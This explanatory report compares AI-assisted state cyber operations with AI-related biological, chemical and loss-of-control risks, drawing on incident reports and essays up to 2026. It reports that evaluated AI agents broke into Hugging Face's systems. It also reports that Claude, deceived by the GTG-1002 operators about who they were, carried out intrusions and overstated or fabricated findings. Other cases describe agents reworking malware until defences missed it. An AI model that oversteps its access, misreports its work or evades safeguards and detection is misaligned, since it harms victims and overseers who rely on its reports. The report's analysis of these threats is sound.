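# Is state use of AI for cyber attacks the most pressing AI danger? A comparison with biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control

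## The four threats and what ranking them involves

Discussion of the gravest harms from artificial intelligence (AI) centres on four threats. AI could worsen three that already existed: state hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The fourth, AI systems that escape human control, comes from AI itself. Many officials, AI companies and security researchers now rank state hacking with AI first. Others disagree, partly over facts, such as how much AI helps an already skilled intruder, and partly because people use the word "pressing" in at least five ways.

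The AI discussed here is mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them to write software and answer scientific questions. Increasingly, the models also work as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Most of the difficulty arises because the skill that helps a company repair its software also helps an intruder break into it.

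### The threats in brief

In a state cyber operation, a government agency or a group that works for one enters or disrupts computer systems without authorisation. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). It linked them to a group that security firms call Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, and that the US government ties to Russia's security service. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing power. At the heating plant, security software blocked a destructive program, and the heat supply continued. In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that the same campaign had targeted a second heat and power plant.

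Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things to make people ill or kill them. Their particular danger is that some pathogens are contagious and can spread far beyond the place of an attack. AI could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

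Chemical weapons poison people with toxic substances. Their effects don't spread from person to person, so the quantity released and the number of people nearby limit the harm. The same survey cites an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to software meant to make molecules less toxic, so that it made them more toxic instead. Designing a toxic molecule is still a long way from having a weapon, because someone has to make the substance and deliver it.

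Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. It needs no human attacker. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three factors had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

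People stopped that incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so by that stricter definition the breach was just a warning. It was also a computer intrusion with no state behind it, which shows that the four threats can overlap.

### What states do in cyberspace

In March 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a congressional committee that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would keep trying to enter government and private networks to collect intelligence, create options for later disruption, and make money (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Adding outright destruction gives four kinds of operation.

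Espionage copies information and leaves the system running, as in the AI-assisted campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 under the name GTG-1002. Theft takes money or other assets. Gabbard said North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone, money that helps pay for the country's weapons programmes.

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime so that it can be disrupted in a crisis. The standard example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners warned in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept some of its footholds for at least five years. The agencies judged that neither the targets nor the behaviour fitted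 ordinary espionage. Once inside, the group renewed its access and did little else.

Sabotage is the use of access to do damage, as in the attack on the Polish heating plant. That attack began with a long infiltration and the theft of sensitive operational information, and only then turned to destruction. One operation can pass through several kinds of activity, and a defender who finds an intruder halfway cannot always tell which kind it will become. This also makes harm hard to count, because a pre-positioned group may have broken nothing so far but still matter for what it could do in a war.

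### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders go through roughly the same stages whatever their purpose. Security specialists call this sequence the attack chain or kill chain. Intruders first study the target and look for a way in, often a vulnerability (a flaw in software or hardware that lets an outsider do what the system should forbid). They prepare the means to use it, then enter. Once inside, they widen their access until they reach the systems they want, and they hide to keep that access. Finally, they carry out their purpose, which may be to copy, steal, wait or destroy.

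A claim that AI has "automated" hacking may refer to one of these stages or to all of them. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, an AI system working on its own found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. This is a strong result for one stage, but it doesn't show how the same system would perform on a live network with defenders watching. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for lacking a systematic analysis of the phases of an attack, and proposes a framework that covers the whole chain.

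Some stages of a cyber attack hold attackers back more than others. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises companies to find these bottlenecks and concentrate on keeping their models from removing them.

When human labour limits how many operations a hacking unit can run, automating the last few human decisions adds far more operations than their share of the work suggests. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the labour in each operation, the same staff can run 1/(1 − *f*) times as many. That is twice as many if *f* is 50 per cent, ten times as many if it is 90 per cent, and a hundred times as many if it is 99 per cent.

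### Where AI comes in, and what it adds

AI can play three roles in a harmful project: adviser, tool and agent. An adviser answers questions while a person does the work. A tool does part of the work, and an agent does most of it while people set the goal and perhaps approve a few steps.

AI can fill all three roles in a cyber operation, since nearly everything in it happens on computers. The Frontier Model Forum found that AI companies' safety policies typically set separate thresholds for models that enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks and for systems that can execute an attack from start to finish without human intervention.

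AI agents can do less of the work of making biological or chemical weapons than of carrying out cyber attacks. A model can advise a novice, specialised software can design a protein or a molecule, and agents can now operate such software and some laboratory equipment. But a person must still obtain the materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle these steps are. In loss of control, by contrast, the AI system itself is the actor.

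The measure that matters for misuse, meaning harm that people bring about on purpose with AI, is uplift. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the scale or speed of its work, that AI adds beyond what other tools already give. For the chance of success it is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with other tools

An uplift study estimates how much an AI model helps people by giving the same task to people with the model and to people with, for example, only the internet. A test score measures what the model can do, and a model can score high without providing any uplift. A trained virologist may gain little from a model that knows as much as virologists do, and a novice may gain the knowledge but still fail for lack of equipment. Conversely, a mediocre model can greatly help an organisation that lacks only staff.

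In the evidence on biology up to late 2025, models matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but the early uplift studies that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews found small effects or none. A later study found that models without the relevant safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful work) gave substantial help, though even that study used stand-in tasks. Researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because testing actual weapons work could break national laws or weapons treaties.

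States already employ skilled hackers, who may gain little from extra knowledge but a lot from extra speed and scale. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company policies concentrate on low-skilled actors and generally set no thresholds for the well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most harm.

Measuring uplift also keeps the comparison between threats fair, because the ranking then counts only the danger that AI adds. Volt Typhoon's oldest known footholds, for example, date from 2019 or earlier, well before ChatGPT, so they should not count as a danger from AI. Uplift does not apply to loss of control, because there is no attacker to help. The evidence for that threat has to show what AI systems can do, whether they tend to do it against people's wishes, and what access their surroundings give them.

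### Five meanings of "most pressing"

National security analysts often write risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies that formula to AI. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities; vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit; consequence is the harm that results. AI can raise all three at once. Because the terms are multiplied, an unlikely danger can still be a large risk if its consequence is enormous, and a term close to zero can make the risk small even when the others are large. But a person who calls a danger "most pressing" may mean something other than that it scores highest on this formula.

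| Meaning | The question behind it |
|---|---|
| Likeliest soon | Which threat will most probably do serious harm in the next few years? |
| Most harmful on average | Which has the largest expected harm, that is, probability multiplied by harm? |
| Worst at the extreme | Which has the gravest tail risk, the small chance of an outcome far worse than the usual one? |
| Most neglected | Which receives the least effort for its size? |
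| Most open to prevention | Where would further effort avert the most harm? |

The same facts can put a different threat first in each row. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expected cyber to see some of the largest and earliest effects of AI. Lohn added that cyber is not usually as directly disastrous as nuclear war or the development of pathogens, though cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost all other domains. The first point is decisive when ranking by date, and the second when ranking by worst case. Loss of control ranks high for tail risk because its likelihood is uncertain and its severity potentially extreme, but it has no settled place in the first row.

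The ranking changes again if it accounts for neglect and preventability. Developers have tested their models less for chemical risks than for biological ones, so someone could consider chemical weapons the smallest of the four threats and still think the next researcher should study them. Biological weapons can be stopped at a physical checkpoint, because companies that make custom DNA can screen orders. There are fewer such checkpoints for software, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, since anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

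A security official who puts cyber attacks first and a biosecurity researcher who objects may agree on every probability, because the official is ranking threats by how likely they are to happen soon and the researcher by how bad the worst case would be. Other disagreements are substantive, and some concern where AI is heading. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps: people who think the technology is overhyped, people who expect it to be powerful but manageable, like electricity, and people who expect increasingly autonomous systems that may escape control. People in the third camp have a reason to put loss of control first that people in the first camp will not accept.

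### The claim under study

The claim is that the use of AI by state actors for cyber operations is the most pressing danger from AI over about the next three years, to the end of 2029. It has three parts, and each could be false even if the other two were true.

The choice of cyber fails if biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control ranks higher in whichever sense of "pressing" is in use.

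Even if hacking is the most pressing AI danger, state hacking may not be the most pressing kind. Lohn points out that states have some of the most advanced capabilities, but criminals, usually after money, have carried out many of the most disruptive attacks. Gabbard listed ransomware groups, which typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment, alongside the four hostile states. If AI mainly helps people who lack skill, criminals may gain more from it than intelligence services do. State and criminal hackers are also hard to separate, because some governments shelter or direct criminal gangs, and some gangs include moonlighting state hackers. A gang counts here as a state actor if a government directs it, but not if the government merely tolerates it.

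The time limit matters because the order may change. Cyber attacks could rank first until 2029 and then fall behind loss of control as AI agents grow more capable, or defenders could use the same models to catch up with attackers. Three years is a working limit, long enough for several generations of models and short enough for present evidence to be relevant.

The claim is also fairly new. From 2023 to 2025 biological weapons dominated the discussion of AI misuse, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because of biological and chemical risks. Hacking caused less alarm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that some fifty experts who met in Washington in July 2025 broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental. By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had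 chosen cyber for its first technical report on managing a single kind of risk. Over the following months, as models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared, cyber became a central concern for officials.

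## The case for putting state cyber operations first

The case for ranking state hacking first rests on four claims. States already use AI in live operations. They have the motive, staff, money and targets to keep doing so. Cyber attacks need no laboratory, and attackers can repeat them at scale. AI models improve within months, while the organisations under attack take years to replace weak systems. The best-known advocates mostly argue one part of this case, and several do not rank cyber above all other AI dangers.

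### From present use to future danger

The case for putting state cyber operations first rests mainly on the claim that the danger has already arrived. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this claim in 2026 while discussing Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, he said that cyber risk "obviously is here now" and that future models might be just as good at biological or nuclear threats. He wanted the government to be able to test for all of them. His remarks support ranking cyber first by date, but they leave open which threat could do the most harm.

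The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, took a similar position on 22 June 2026. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the leaders of six agencies wrote that adversaries were already using AI to move faster. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's predictions, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that they were concerned that these models could find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale.

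The Five Eyes agencies named no state in their warning and did not compare cyber attacks with any other threat. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connected the warning to fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would catch up with American AI, but the agencies did not make that connection.

States can sustain cyber operations for longer than criminal gangs, which need their campaigns to make money. Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes an example in *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). A group of Chinese contractors that the FBI calls QTFY operated from May 2018 until June 2026. Their employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The group's intrusions reached US Department of Energy laboratories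 and the National Institutes of Health. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind the group's scanning and relay systems.

Lee also points out that human engineers built QTFY's scanning system years before anyone thought of giving the job to an AI agent. The case is therefore strong evidence of state persistence, but not evidence that AI makes attackers more capable. The same is true of the 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024, a figure that officials and business people in Taiwan repeatedly quoted to Lee. The count rose about 10 per cent to 2.63 million in 2025, and nobody has shown how much of the rise came from AI.

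The third claim is that cyber attacks cost little to repeat, because software is cheap to copy and a method that works once will often work wherever the same weakness exists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating a single approach with small changes. Anthropic's explanation is that autonomy lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were once not worth attacking become worthwhile.

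In a hypothetical case, an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of getting data worth $100,000, so an attempt is worth at most $5,000. If skilled labour makes each attempt cost $10,000, the target is not worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the target becomes worth attacking even though its security has not changed. Intelligence services consider more than money, but they too have limited staff and have to leave some targets alone.

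*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan OpenAI published in April 2026, gives the fullest account of the pace of change. OpenAI thought it almost certain that advanced cyber capability would spread around the world, with competitors in hostile countries close behind the American leaders. It contrasted this with ageing systems, inconsistent patching and flaws in widely used open-source components. The Five Eyes agencies worried particularly about operational systems with long update cycles.

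Copying AI models could speed up the spread of hacking capabilities. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, reports that Anthropic has accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

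This last claim is a forecast, and it is the weakest of the four because defenders can use the same models. OpenAI itself was confident that AI could give defence the advantage if trusted defenders got the tools quickly enough.

### What the advocates stand to gain

Most of the people making this case have an interest in it. The Five Eyes agencies exist to deal with cyber security, and they were urging company boards to give it more attention and money. The main priority of Kratsios's office is American leadership in emerging technology, including AI, and he described Mythos as a chance to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world". The cyber danger fits that priority well because American models can also counter it.

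OpenAI's plan promotes Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for giving vetted defenders more permissive models. It also argues against limiting such models to very few partners, when OpenAI's rival Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) is even more direct, announcing a threat report and advertising a security product on the same page.

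The companies selling the defence also hold the records of the misuse, so there is often no disinterested party to ask. This does not refute the evidence, but it is a reason to look harder at percentages and at claims that something is the first of its kind.

In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, Mahmood (2026) accepts nearly every premise of this case but does not rank cyber first. Mahmood says that AI can uncover thousands of software flaws, that hostile states will want to steal American models, and that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from doing so. But Mahmood calls it a mistake to fixate on cyber alone, partly because defending against a laboratory-designed virus would probably cost far more than making one.

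### The GTG-1002 campaign

The GTG-1002 case did the most to make this argument concrete. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

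The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside a framework that assigned tasks to several copies of the model and tracked the results. They got past the safeguards by deceiving the model about who they were and what the work was for. People chose the targets. Claude then studied the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

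The operators kept a few decisions for themselves. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and had the final say on what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic reconstructed, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations a second, faster than any human team could.

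Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the tempo and pattern of activity and the volume of requests. If staff time limited the group, handing that much work to AI would let the same people run five to ten times as many operations.

The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check everything Claude claimed, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. It would be unwise to assume that later models err as often as those of September 2025.

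The group added little technology of its own, relying overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use every day and putting its custom work into connecting them. Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and less money might now be able to carry out similar attacks. This would increase the danger from cyber attacks but weaken the case for singling out states.

### Doubts about the percentage and the attribution

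In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the research firm Forrester accepted that the campaign was a significant step but questioned how Anthropic had described it. Forrester said the attack was not quite autonomous or fully agentic, since people were still involved, and that the AI had "allegedly" done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It would also have liked Anthropic to map the campaign to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' techniques, so that defenders could compare it with other attacks.

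There is less disagreement about autonomy than it seems, because Anthropic had itself described the human approvals. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is harder to assess. It measures a share of tactical work, and the remaining 10 to 20 per cent included choosing the targets and deciding to break in, which may matter more than all the rest combined. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the figure without its logs.

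The attribution is just as hard to check. Anthropic expressed high confidence in it, but its report on GTG-1002 gives no evidence for the link to China and no technical traces that other investigators could compare with those of known Chinese groups. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, Anthropic believes the group's goals align with those of the Ministry of State Security. Shared goals are weaker evidence of state backing than orders or payments would be.

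Anthropic has not replied point by point, but its September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint by publishing technical indicators for several other groups. It also attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored actor, a more cautious wording than in the original report.

According to Lawfare's analysis, speed and scale help attackers who care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden, while Western governments will probably keep to slower, quieter methods. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes several requests a second would be more useful to a group that wants as much data as it can get in a week than to a pre-positioning group such as Volt Typhoon, whose footholds are useful only while they stay secret.

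### State-linked cases in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most detailed espionage case concerns a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies and arms companies.

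The group repeatedly targeted drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out the design, including details of an unannounced product. The group also took data from a technology authority in North Africa: more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

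The group used AI at every stage, including to evade detection, which bears directly on the claim that defenders are too slow. AI agents monitored whether security products had started to detect the group's malicious software. When one did, the agents altered the software and retested it until the product no longer detected it. In the past, each new detection slowed intruders down because they had to rebuild their tools. Anthropic argues that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted this burden to defenders. It hasn't published figures on how long each round took, or on how often defences that look for suspicious behaviour, rather than for a particular program, still caught the group.

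Another case, GTG-10007, shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a state operation. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They targeted about fifty organisations. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker) in one month. Thirteen AI agents also collected public material on a schedule, including from US military websites, and the choice of material matched the priorities of a state intelligence service.

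Anthropic named no state sponsor. The operators also focused their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence unit. Without evidence that a government directed them, they don't count as a state actor and the case doesn't support the claim, even if their work might interest a government.

Private criminals and activists ran comparable operations. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate customers of one software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A single French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. Anthropic concluded that intent now distinguishes state groups from other attackers better than sophistication does. If so, the second claim is somewhat weaker, because AI is reducing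 states' lead in skill, although they keep their advantages in patience, funding and legal protection at home.

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream reported that up to eight AI agents had worked through Taiwanese government networks over four days in early July. According to Lee, the agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible. It reported no disruption.

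Dream called this the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government, but Anthropic had said in 2025 that GTG-1002 had gained access to government agencies, with most of the work automated. Security companies have a reason to announce firsts, so the ministry's confirmation matters more here than Dream's label.

Later that month the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using China's DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malware development. Of all the evidence on state groups, this comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. However, the figure counts all attacks, and the number of successful ones may not have doubled. The groups may also have grown or received new orders over the same period, which could explain some of the increase.

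### Google's reports from February to November

Google's threat intelligence group, GTIG, regularly publishes a survey of how hostile groups use AI. The February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described how, in late 2025, AI helped these groups research targets faster, deceive victims better and develop malware more quickly. GTIG had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape", according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*.

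In May Google described a shift towards using generative models on an industrial scale. In the September edition, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, Google found that several state groups were keen to develop AI agents for attacks. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reported that one Chinese group was experimenting with a system to automate both breaking in and the work that follows. By 16 November Google judged that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

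That threshold is lower than the publicity suggested. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, quotes Google's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". GTIG's analysts placed the threat at Stage 5 of their scale, in which AI models carry out several steps of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. Google did report full automation of one narrower task, in which systems watch for software updates, work out which flaw an update repairs, and build an attack on that flaw. Organisations that delay their updates are exposed to these attacks.

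Within nine months, the same team went from seeing no breakthrough to declaring a new era. Some of that change may be marketing. But the activity it described did change, from people asking a chatbot for help to agents carrying out several stages of an intrusion. Anthropic and Dream saw the same development in different places.

### How four states use AI

The differences between the four states follow mainly from what each wants.

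| State | Purposes in these cases | Documented uses of AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Espionage against governments, companies and research institutions | Nearly every stage of an intrusion; early work on automated attack systems; some influence work | Anthropic, SecurityWeek, Lee |
| Russia | Espionage connected with the war in Ukraine, especially on drones and diplomacy | Running deceptive email campaigns, rebuilding detected malware, sorting stolen data | Anthropic |
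| Iran | Approaching chosen people under a false pretext | Finding addresses, researching contacts, translating messages | SecurityWeek |
| North Korea | Stealing cryptocurrency; profiling valuable targets | Research and planning; use across the stages of theft | SecurityWeek |

China has the widest range of documented uses, spread across several separate groups. One, which Google calls Ravine Castle, used Google's Gemini model for tasks ranging from intelligence gathering to writing political propaganda. Another, Basin Castle, used language models to profile targets, write messages in local languages and solve problems after it had broken in. Chinese groups also appear to use both American and Chinese models, which makes it harder for any one developer to cut them off.

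Russia's best-documented use of AI is narrower and tied to a war. The theft of a drone vision system could help an army on the battlefield within months, sooner than most commercial espionage would. Russian state-aligned actors also used Claude to produce propaganda in the Central African Republic, but influence work falls outside the definition of a cyber operation.

Iranian groups seem to use AI largely as a research assistant and translator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the Iranian group APT42 looked up official email addresses and studied its targets' business partners so it could approach the targets with a believable story. It also reports that a North Korean group, UNC2970, used Gemini to profile valuable targets from public information. A second North Korean group, which Google calls Midnight Neptune,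 used AI throughout its cryptocurrency thefts, which fits the regime's need for money.

The differences between states in the table may partly reflect which company's model each group happened to use, so it would be risky to read the table as a ranking of skill. The evidence on Iran and North Korea is mostly short descriptions of what their groups typed into Gemini, whereas Anthropic could follow a Russian group through months of operations. SecurityWeek's account of Google's September findings names Chinese, Iranian and North Korean groups but no Russian one, while Anthropic's fullest espionage case is Russian.

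### How far the cases carry the argument

States' use of AI in live cyber operations is now about as certain as anything in this field. Model developers and outside security firms both report it, drawing on different kinds of records. The cases also show that a few operators can target many victims at once and that agents finish in hours work that used to occupy a team, although the most precise timings come from criminal cases, not state ones.

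The recorded state-linked cases involving AI are espionage and theft, and none caused major damage such as a power cut, a hospital closure or a death. Greater AI autonomy would not necessarily change that. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm separately, and it found that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. How a state uses access depends on its aims, and so far the states using AI have mostly wanted information or money.

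The cases also include no attack that would have been impossible without AI. None of the operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, similarly said that the attacks behind Google's November warning exploited problems that victims had failed to fix, only faster and more widely. Measuring what AI adds for a state with thousands of hackers requires knowing what those hackers would have done without it, which nobody has been able to observe. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that AI causes, but it judges this from the speed, scale and depth of each operation and has no similar group working without AI for comparison.

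AI companies can also see only the misuse of their own models, a limit Anthropic acknowledged in its report on GTG-1002. Dream could not establish which model the intruders in Taiwan had used. Developers of Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products, according to Lee's essay. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no records with any developer. The published cases therefore probably undercount state use, perhaps badly.

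The operations Anthropic reported are also unrepresentative because it chose the most notable and novel ones it had found, so the typical case is probably less impressive. None of the cyber operations in its September report used its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The record up to late 2026 mostly shows what states could do with models a step or more behind the best.

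## The case for putting biological weapons first

The recorded harm from state hacking with AI is mostly stolen data and money. People who put biological weapons first argue that a single successful biological attack could do more harm than all those intrusions combined, although there is no known case of an AI-assisted one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument at length in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic had disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign two months earlier. Amodei knew the cyber evidence well and still called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" among the ways AI could help people cause destruction.

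### Skill, motive and contagion

Killing on a large scale takes both the wish and the ability, and Amodei thinks the same person rarely has both. Anyone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a career to lose. People who want to kill strangers for no benefit rarely get that far. Amodei names some exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Even they did not use a contagious agent, which Amodei explains by saying they couldn't make or obtain one.

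Amodei worries that an AI model could guide a person of average ability through the complex process of making a biological weapon over weeks or months, helping to fix each failure as it comes up, much as technical support helps a customer with a broken computer. A disturbed loner would then have a virologist's abilities without the years of study that now stop most such people.

The expected number of attempts each year is the number of people able to make one multiplied by the share who would try. Suppose 10,000 people have the ability and one in a million of them would try in a given year, which gives one attempt a century. If AI raised the number of able people to ten million, the same share would give ten attempts a year. By Amodei's reasoning, the share would rise too, because the newcomers would not have gone through the long training that keeps most dangerous people out. These figures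 are invented and most attempts would presumably fail, but they show why Amodei cares so much about how many people have the ability.

A single successful attack could do great harm because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Amodei expects much of the damage to happen before they can respond. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but argues that, across millions of people and a few years, there is a serious risk of a major attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

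Amodei also describes the more remote danger of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating it. Existing organisms might be unable to break down mirror organisms, which in the worst case could crowd out other life. The scientists thought mirror bacteria might be possible in one to a few decades, but he fears that an AI model far more capable than today's could shorten that time. This danger matters more for the worst case than for the risk up to 2029.

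Amodei gives two reasons for concentrating on biology instead of cyber. Cyber attacks are much less likely to kill people, and certainly would not kill on the same scale. Defence also has a better chance in cyber, where he sees "at least some hope" that it could keep up with AI-driven attacks if people invest in it properly. He still expects the cyber threat to become serious and unprecedented.

Amodei ranks biological attacks above cyber attacks, but his ranking covers only the use of AI for destruction. Later in the essay he writes that people should probably worry substantially more about governments and other powerful organisations using AI to seize or keep power than about destruction. His main concerns there are autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning, and hacking is secondary.

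### Order of arrival and order of severity

Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks to cybersecurity were very real. He thought biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. Taken alone, the passage could suggest that he now put cyber first.

But the June essay lists the dangers in the order he expects them to arrive, and the January essay ranks them by how much harm they could do, so the two are compatible. In January he had already pointed out that AI-led cyber attacks had happened and biological ones had not. In June he still described biological weapons as a possible threat to millions. He also proposed compulsory outside testing of frontier models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed up the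 other three.

A danger that arrives first can be far less serious than a later one. Suppose one danger starts this year and kills 100 people annually, while another starts in two years and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million. Once both are present, the second has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, a hundred times that of the first. But in most years it would kill nobody, so anyone ranking the two by recorded deaths would wrongly put the first one higher.

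The date a danger arrives matters for preparation, because safeguards take time to build. Drawing on a laboratory trial it helped to run, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, argues that companies should develop safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them. The filters that block weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a danger that is a year away can need work now. If Amodei is right about "soon", biological risk falls well inside the period to the end of 2029, and the early arrival of cyber attacks doesn't settle which threat will matter most over that period.

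### What the models know

Amodei's claim that AI breaks the link between motive and skill depends on how much the models help. They do very well on written tests. The best-known one, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about problems that come up in laboratory work, often with images. Test-takers have to pick out every correct statement from a list, so lucky guesses are rare. Virologists got 22.1 per cent right on questions in their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and any help they liked except AI or colleagues. The leading model in the original study got 43.8 per cent, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

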